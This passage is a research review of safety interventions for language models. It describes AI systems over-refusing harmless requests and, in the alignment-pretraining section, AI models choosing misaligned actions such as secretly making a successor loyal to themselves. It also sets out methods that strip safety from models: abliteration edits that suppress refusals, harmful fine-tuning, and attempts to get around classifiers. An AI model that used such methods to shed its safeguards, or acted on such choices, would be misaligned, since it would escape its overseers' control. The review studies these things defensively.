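In a follow-up from the same group, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text and introduced the rewritten text and refusals either at the beginning, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never.

With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. With the special decoding method, starting at the beginning worked best, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant.

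The result for safe-only text supports adding safety data, but it doesn't confirm that filtering is worse than doing nothing, because the comparison had no model trained on unfiltered text. Starting later also meant using less safety data in total. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model, so the amount alone can't explain their results.

These findings are compatible with Lu and colleagues' evidence that safety text must come last. In their study, going back to ordinary web text removed the benefit. Sam and colleagues' models never went back, because the safety data stayed in the mixture from its introduction until the end of pretraining.

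The safety data did not make the models less capable. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% with safety data from the beginning and 36.1% with safe text only. Models that received the data earlier also complied with slightly more harmless requests.

### Internal edits to the safety-pretrained models

The intermediate checkpoints from Safety Pretraining are public, so other researchers could test which measures still work after tampering. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared six of these checkpoints and four other open models before and after internal edits intended to suppress refusals. They gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

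They report that refusal training alone was the most fragile, while combined data measures were partly robust. The model trained on safe text, rewritten text, refusals and tags still refused most harmful prompts after the edits and changed the least of the safety-pretrained models. The model trained on just safe and rewritten text had the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts before the edits but lost many of those refusals afterwards.

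The evidence for the combined measures is better than the evidence about refusal training alone, because every listed checkpoint trained on refusal data was also trained on safe and rewritten text. Refusals were harder to remove from models trained with the refusal dialogues than from models trained without them. This suggests that refusal data can help as part of a mixture, but it is little evidence of how well refusal data would work by itself.

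The test was also small, with 50 harmful prompts, so a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Qwen3 lost no refusals, although it had none of these pretraining measures, so a model that still refuses after the edits is not necessarily robust. The edits may have missed whatever its refusals depend on. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the results arise because combined measures spread safety across more of the model's internal features, which is plausible but would need a direct test.

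### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data also contain a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research on deceptive models. A base model that continues text as an "AI assistant" might draw on these descriptions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

The researchers trained one model on the ordinary pretraining mixture and another on a version with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary mixture plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other in high-stakes situations. They then gave each base model scenarios with two possible actions, such as designing a successor to follow the developers' goals or secretly making it loyal to the current model. The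 table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The most quoted result, the fall from 45% to 9%, comes from scenarios that the synthetic documents covered closely, with about 2,800 documents per scenario. The fall from 40% to 6% is better evidence, because the researchers wrote no documents for those scenarios. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, so the trained models may partly have learned to pick whichever option sounds more principled.

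A model that chose at random would score 50%. The ordinary model's 45% therefore shows little tendency towards misalignment, and the 51% after adding documents about misaligned AI is close to chance. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that good examples help than that bad ones do harm.

All four models then received the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned examples. The difference survived post-training, but the post-training data mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and included little that would change the models' answers to these scenarios. Post-training that addressed the same behaviour would be a harder test. The model trained on misaligned examples also ended up less misaligned than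 the ordinary one, perhaps because behaviour that a model represents clearly is easier to train away.

Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of changing the pretraining data without pretraining a new model. They trained a finished base model on one billion more tokens, half of them synthetic documents. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained with the documents throughout. Each of these models took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, and a frontier model takes far more. If computing time rises in proportion to the number of tokens, the extra billion would take fewer than 40 hours on the same hardware, not counting the work of writing the documents.

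In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding documents late in training was enough, even though they made up only about 0.1% of the training data. In Lu and colleagues' study, a window of about the same share had a clear effect at 49 billion tokens but an uncertain one at 504 billion. However, the two studies measured different things. Tice and colleagues tested the model on almost exactly the choices their documents described, whereas Lu and colleagues tested whether safety text affected how well refusals survived a later stage of training.

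Average scores on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, and accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 66% to 55% when the documents were present throughout. Some of this drop could be chance, because each model was pretrained only once. It is also unclear whether the same share of documents would work in a much larger model, or one with far more post-training.

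### Missing knowledge and refusal

Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge, which is different from teaching a model to refuse. For a harmful request x,

P(harmful help | x) = P(attempt | x) · P(correct | x, attempt).

Refusal training makes a model attempt fewer harmful requests, while missing knowledge makes its attempts less accurate. Suppose one model attempts 5% of harmful requests and gets 80% of those attempts right, while another attempts 95% and gets 4% right. Both give harmful help on about 4% of requests, so a test that counts only harmful help would give them similar scores.

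Tampering would affect the two models very differently. If someone trained away the first model's refusals, so that it attempted 95% of the requests, its rate of harmful help would rise to 76%. The second model already refuses few requests, so its rate would stay at 4% until someone taught it the missing facts.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to keep 6.9-billion-parameter models ignorant of biological weapons. They tested the models with questions about biology, as a relatively harmless stand-in for that knowledge. They searched 550 billion tokens of training data for terms from the field. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two such terms, more than 8% of the total. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of these documents in the last stage of pretraining.

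Removing the documents brought the models close to chance on questions where they couldn't compare the possible answers, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. When trained on about 300 million tokens of text from the missing field, the filtered models resisted relearning it for more than ten times as much training as models with the post-training safeguards in the comparison. Harmless training on other subjects did not restore the knowledge.

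To get this durability, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models from the beginning, because removing what a model has already learned is much harder than adding documents to a finished base model. Tice and colleagues' method avoids this drawback. The filtering itself needed less than 1% of the computing used for training, so most of the extra computing is needed by developers who decide to filter after they have trained a model and must train it again.

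The clearest weakness of filtering is that models can still use the missing information when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and tested the models with and without a passage that contained the answer. Given the passage, the filtered models did well. In the formula, the passage raises the probability of a correct answer, and filtering does not make the model less willing to attempt one. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's activations on dangerous material, made it harder for models to use the passages. But no combination of defences withstood both further training and a passage with the answer.

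(This weakness could be useful in a commercial service. A provider could give trusted researchers access to a database of the missing material and keep it from everyone else. And if a user can already find the right passage, the model may not add much to what the passage gives them.)

Missing knowledge doesn't make a model admit that it doesn't know. A filtered model might invent an answer to a dangerous question, as the tuned models that Sadi and colleagues tested did with ordinary facts. A developer who wants a clear refusal would still have to train for one.

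O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. This would explain why it succeeded with biology and failed in Safety Pretraining. Tice and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well, because removing discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, and such choices reflect a tendency rather than a missing fact. However, their questions spelled out both actions, so the model could choose well without having learned to recognise the danger. A model that receives an ordinary harmful request has to recognise the danger itself, and may need to have seen some harmful text to do so.

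## Changing behaviour in post-training or with external filters

Few developers can afford to pretrain a model again just to change which requests it refuses, but they can usually correct its refusals with a few hundred fine-tuning examples. Later fine-tuning can undo the correction just as easily, even when its purpose is unrelated, such as when a customer trains the model to write better product descriptions.

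### Stock refusals and why models forget them

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that refusals are easy to erase partly because they are repetitive. They gave 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared the first five words of the responses. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of responses to ordinary instructions, but over 20% of responses to harmful ones. Half of Llama's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

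They call this an outlier mode and define it by two properties. The responses to harmful requests resemble each other far more than ordinary responses do, and they have a much higher perplexity,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ),

where T is the number of tokens in the response. A high perplexity means that the original model would rarely have written that text.

To see how models learn such responses, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of harmful and ordinary instructions. They paired the harmful ones with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or a safe response written for each request. The model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence about equally quickly. Within about 100 steps, it reproduced either one almost perfectly, even for harmful instructions it had not trained on.

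The individually written responses never came close to a perfect match, but this means little because the score measured overlap with one target text, and a model can explain a danger well in other words. The researchers also scored only responses to harmful instructions, so the test doesn't show whether the model gave the fixed text to harmless ones too.

Their gradient measurements are more informative. If the target token is t, the loss −log p(t) changes the output vector w_k of each token k in proportion to

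(p(k) − 1[k = t]) · h,

where h is the last activation and 1[k = t] is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. The change is close to zero when the model already expects the target and large when it does not. For Llama 3 8B, the gradient had a size of 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for the unrelated sentence and 7.3 for the individual responses. The losses were 6.74, 7.09 and 1.23. If these are averages per token, the model gave a typical token of the fixed refusal a probability of about 0.1%, compared with 29% for the individual responses.

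These figures come from one batch of four prompts. A low probability for one exact sentence also doesn't mean the model rarely refuses, because it can word a refusal in many ways. Zhang and colleagues accept that base models sometimes refuse, and their claim is about the narrow set of responses that safety training teaches.

Such refusals should be fragile because later fine-tuning on harmless data usually contains nothing that maintains them, so any drift towards what the model would otherwise have written weakens them. When half of the refusals share an opening, a change that makes this opening less likely affects all of those refusals at once. In Labunets's experiment with varied first words, no single direction controlled the refusals as completely, which fits this explanation.

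Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction on three base models. They trained each one on 9,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions, and then on another 10,000 ordinary ones. They paired the harmful instructions with stock refusals, the matching chat model's responses, or that chat model's analyses of why each request was harmful. The table shows the share of requests in AdvBench, a set of direct harmful instructions, that got a harmful answer.

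| Base model | Safety responses in training | After safety training | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Stock refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Chat model's responses | 46.5% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Analyses of the harm | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Stock refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Chat model's responses | 18.3% | 73.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Analyses of the harm | 10.5% | 70.1% |
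| Llama 3 8B | Stock refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Chat model's responses | 37.7% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Analyses of the harm | 35.1% | 60.6% |

After harmless fine-tuning, the models trained on analyses were the safest, but mostly because they started out safer. In Qwen, the fine-tuning multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 3.1 for models trained on stock refusals and 3.5 for those trained on analyses. In Mistral the factor was about 20 for both. Only in Llama was the increase clearly smaller with analyses (2.8, compared with 5.5). The evidence that explanations make a model safer is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make its safety last.

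No choice of wording solved the problem, and all nine models gave harmful answers to between 59% and 87% of the requests in the end. Preference tuning did not solve it either. Mistral 7B Instruct gave harmful answers to 0.06% of the requests after safety training with DPO, but to 75.4% after harmless fine-tuning. Preference pairs chosen for natural wording lowered the final figure only to 71.3%. A nearly perfect score at release is evidently a poor guide to how the model will behave after a customer has fine-tuned it.

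### Protecting refusals while a customer fine-tunes the model

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers. The customer chooses the data, but the company controls the training and can add its own terms to the loss. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) use this control in a defence called SAFEHOLD, which they tested on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

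The researchers first tested what harmful fine-tuning destroys. They trained three of the models on 300 harmful requests with harmful answers, after which the models complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in one test. Yet classifiers trained on the models' late-layer activations still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97, which fits the two-step account of refusal. Because the researchers trained new classifiers for the fine-tuned models, this shows only that the information was still there, and the models may have represented it differently.

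The probability of starting a refusal changed much more. Tian and colleagues added up the probabilities of 22 common refusal openings. Across the five models, the total was 0.52 to 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning and 0.03 to 0.07 after it. With SAFEHOLD in place during the same fine-tuning, the total was 0.34 to 0.77.

The company prepares SAFEHOLD by choosing eight harmful requests and one refusal text. For each request i, it records the original model's probabilities for the first token of the response, qᵢ. Every training update then lowers

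L = L(customer) + 0.6 · (1/8) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ) + L(refusal),

where pᵢ is the current model's version of the same probabilities. L(customer) is the ordinary SFT loss on the customer's data, and L(refusal) is the SFT loss on the whole refusal text, averaged over the eight requests.

The middle term penalises the model for moving towards openings that it used to avoid. Suppose that the original model opened with compliance 5% of the time and with a refusal 95% of the time, and that training on the customer's data reversed these figures. The divergence would then be 0.95 · log(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.95), or about 2.65. It would be zero if the model returned to its original behaviour.

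Protecting the first token is not enough, because a model can begin a refusal and then give the harmful content anyway. After one harmful fine-tuning run, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had a probability above 0.9 of opening with a refusal on 32 of the test requests. On 22 of them, it began to refuse and then continued with harmful content. The last term of the loss is meant to prevent this by training the model on the complete refusal.

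| Training | Harmful code requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Original models, no fine-tuning | 52.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, no defence | 95.1% |
| With first-token probabilities protected | 71.9% |
| With training on the whole refusal | 43.3% |
| With both (SAFEHOLD) | 23.1% |

These are averages over the five models and three sets of requests for malicious code. A version that protected the first-token probabilities and trained on only the first token of the refusal reached 61.7%, so the later tokens mattered.

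SAFEHOLD's 23.1% is well below the original models' 52.0%, so the defence gave the models new refusal training as well as preserving existing refusals. Eight requests were enough to affect hundreds of others, which is easiest to explain if the models already recognised harm and only needed a stronger link between recognising it and refusing.

The defended models refused 2.7% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 4.3% for the original models. The harmfully tuned models without the defence refused 59.0%. This is odd because they complied with 95% of harmful requests, so the original models are the more useful comparison.

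The method also seems sensitive to its settings. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, harmful compliance averaged 34.8% with the chosen weight for the refusal term, 69.7% with half that weight and 59.2% with double that weight. A company might have to search for suitable weights for each new model.

SAFEHOLD's refusal text begins "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the kind of stock phrase that Zhang and colleagues found models easily forget. It survives because every update reinforces it. If someone later fine-tuned the model without the extra terms, the refusals would probably fade. The defence therefore suits hosted fine-tuning services and offers little protection once a developer has released the weights.

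### Training on the reasons for refusing

Stock phrases may also cause false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* split the responses in its safety examples into a refusal statement, such as an apology, and the reason for refusing, then trained base models on the statement, the reason or both.

The version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on reasons gave no instructions for blowing up a house, which it called illegal and dangerous, but it explained how to blow up a balloon. The version trained on both parts apologised and declined both requests.

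The table shows how many requests each model answered. OKTest, like the safe part of XSTest, contains harmless requests with alarming words, and MaliciousInstruct, like AdvBench, contains harmful requests.

| Base model | Safety responses in training | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement and reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
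| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reason that names the request | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Statement and reason | 1% | 0% | 49% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Statement only | 5% | 1% | 56% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Reason only | 4% | 6% | 75% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Reason that names the request | 6% | 8% | 83% | 85% |

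Leaving out the statement roughly halved false refusals on XSTest in both models. The models also answered a few more of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, but harmful compliance did not increase on four harder safety benchmarks. Llama's average rate on those four was 20% with reasons only and 21% with both reasons and the statement, and Mistral's was 15% and 16%.

The wording of the statement is only part of the problem. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before each reason, Llama answered 44% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 71% without it, even though the greeting contains no refusal. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of a fixed one raised the figure from 39% to 55%, well below the result without any statement.

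A likely explanation is that a fixed opening gives the model an easy pattern to learn. If only the safety examples begin that way, the model can predict the opening from any feature that tends to distinguish them, such as the words "kill" or "shoot". A reason for refusing, such as that counterfeiting damages the economy, is harder to predict from a single word because it depends on what the request is about.

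The researchers tested this by adding the refusal statement only to responses to requests that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, down from 88%, while most other topics changed little. The effect was less specific for "money". Answers to harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 36% when the statement was tied to that word, but also to 42% when it was tied to any of the other four. With only 50 questions per word, some of these differences could be due to chance.

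Even when trained with reasons only, Llama refused 29% of the harmless XSTest requests. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on explanations and found about as many false refusals on XSTest as with fixed refusals, so explanations don't always help. The explanations in their training data came from a chat model, and this or other differences between the two studies could account for the different results.

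If a response has no refusal statement, the user may also not realise that the assistant has declined, and a test that looks for stock phrases would miss the refusal. A developer could instead move the statement to the end of the response. With this change, Llama answered 60% of harmless XSTest requests, up from 39%.

### What external filters check and what they cost

An external filter doesn't change the model's weights. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one that works alongside refusal training. The company also trains its Claude models to refuse requests about making biological or chemical weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what to allow and block. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making restricted chemicals. A language model uses the rules to generate examples for training the classifiers.

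The first version of Constitutional Classifiers checked the user's input and the model's output separately. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it lowered the success rate of attempts to get around the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the second version, says that these increases limited where the company could use the system.

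The second version judges the output together with the request, because an answer can look innocent until one sees the question. Checking every exchange this way would have raised computing costs by 50%. Anthropic therefore put a cheap first stage in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. The average cost of checking a request is then

c₁ + P(flag) · c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages. The share of harmless requests that the system blocks is

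P(flag | harmless) · P(block | harmless, flag).

If the first stage flagged 5% of harmless requests and the second blocked 1% of those, the system would wrongly block 0.05% of harmless requests. The first stage can therefore make many mistakes without users noticing. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.05% during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and estimates that the system adds about 1% more computation.

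Even a rate this small can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter catches 95% of these. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones. The errors probably also affect some users more than others, since a toxicologist is much more likely to trigger a chemical weapons filter than someone asking for recipes.

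The first stage takes little extra compute because it reads activations that the model has to compute anyway. The system is therefore only partly external, and fine-tuning the model could affect it. Tian and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning rotated the direction separating harmful from harmless requests by 54° on average. A classifier trained on the original activations might miss requests after this rotation that a newly trained one would catch.

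A classifier that reads only the text does not have this weakness, because a customer's fine-tuning does not change it. The provider can also adjust the classifier's threshold in a day, or set it differently for different customers, without retraining the model. But the classifier protects only the provider's own service, not downloaded weights.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In September 2026, eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that Anthropic had released one model in two versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the two have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and has additional safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for organisations Anthropic has vetted. Any difference in what the two versions will do must therefore come from outside the weights.

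For cybersecurity, Fable's safeguards use the two-stage design. On most interfaces, requests that the classifiers flag go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the same arrangement for the previous version, Fable 5. The classifiers flagged the company's tests of cyber ability so consistently that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. If the classifiers flag a harmless request, the user may therefore get a weaker answer instead of a refusal, and a count of refusals would not include it.

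Anthropic also tested the model with the production filters off. The table gives its results on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in seven languages.

| Condition | Harmful requests with a harmful response | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 5.33% | 0% |
| With the system prompt used on claude.ai | 0.47% | 0.34% |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. Here it reduced harmful responses by a factor of 11 without changing the weights, but it also made the model refuse about one harmless request in 300. It takes by far the least work of the interventions considered here, although it needs a model that already follows such instructions well.

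Without the system prompt, the model sometimes declined the explicit request and then gave related details. In one case it refused to name a dose for injecting a drug but explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic grades strictly and counted some of these responses as harmful even when they discouraged drug use. A filter that checks the whole output can catch them.

The model itself wrongly refuses so few requests that the filters probably cause most of the wrongly blocked requests in the subjects they cover. When Fable 5 came out, TechSpot reported that an Anthropic representative had acknowledged some harmless requests would go to the older model. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1 to have significantly fewer such errors, but still more than the less capable Opus 5, because the company chose a wider safety margin for the stronger model.

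Filters block some harmless requests by design. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, since attackers often have only the compiled version. Even when the filter works as intended, it blocks researchers who have a legitimate reason to examine a compiled program. The published error rates don't count these cases, so they understate how often the filter affects legitimate users.

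### Where to intervene for each problem

Post-training can fix most of these problems, though there is little evidence that it fixes excess hedging. Eikema and colleagues trained models to match their wording to their confidence, but those models initially hedged too little. The same training should remove needless hedges from consistent answers, but this would need testing on a model that hedges too much. The main exception is dangerous knowledge, which refusal training leaves in the weights.

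| Problem | Where the evidence supports intervening | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals | SFT on reasons for refusing, without a stock statement (*Refuse without Refusal*). If a filter blocks the request, adjust the filter. | Slightly more harmful requests answered on one benchmark |
| Missed harmful requests | SFT on harmful requests paired with refusals (An and colleagues), with an external filter for the most dangerous subjects (Anthropic) | More false refusals, and no filter on downloaded weights |
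| Excess hedging | SFT on answers worded to match the model's confidence (Eikema and colleagues), and preference data that don't reward needless caution | Tested on models that hedged too little |
| Loss of safety after fine-tuning | The fine-tuning itself, if the provider runs it (Tian and colleagues). Safety text late in pretraining may also help (Lu and colleagues). | No protection once others can train the weights freely |
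| Dangerous knowledge | Filtering the pretraining data (O'Brien and colleagues), or an external filter for a finished model | A filtered model can still use facts supplied in the prompt |
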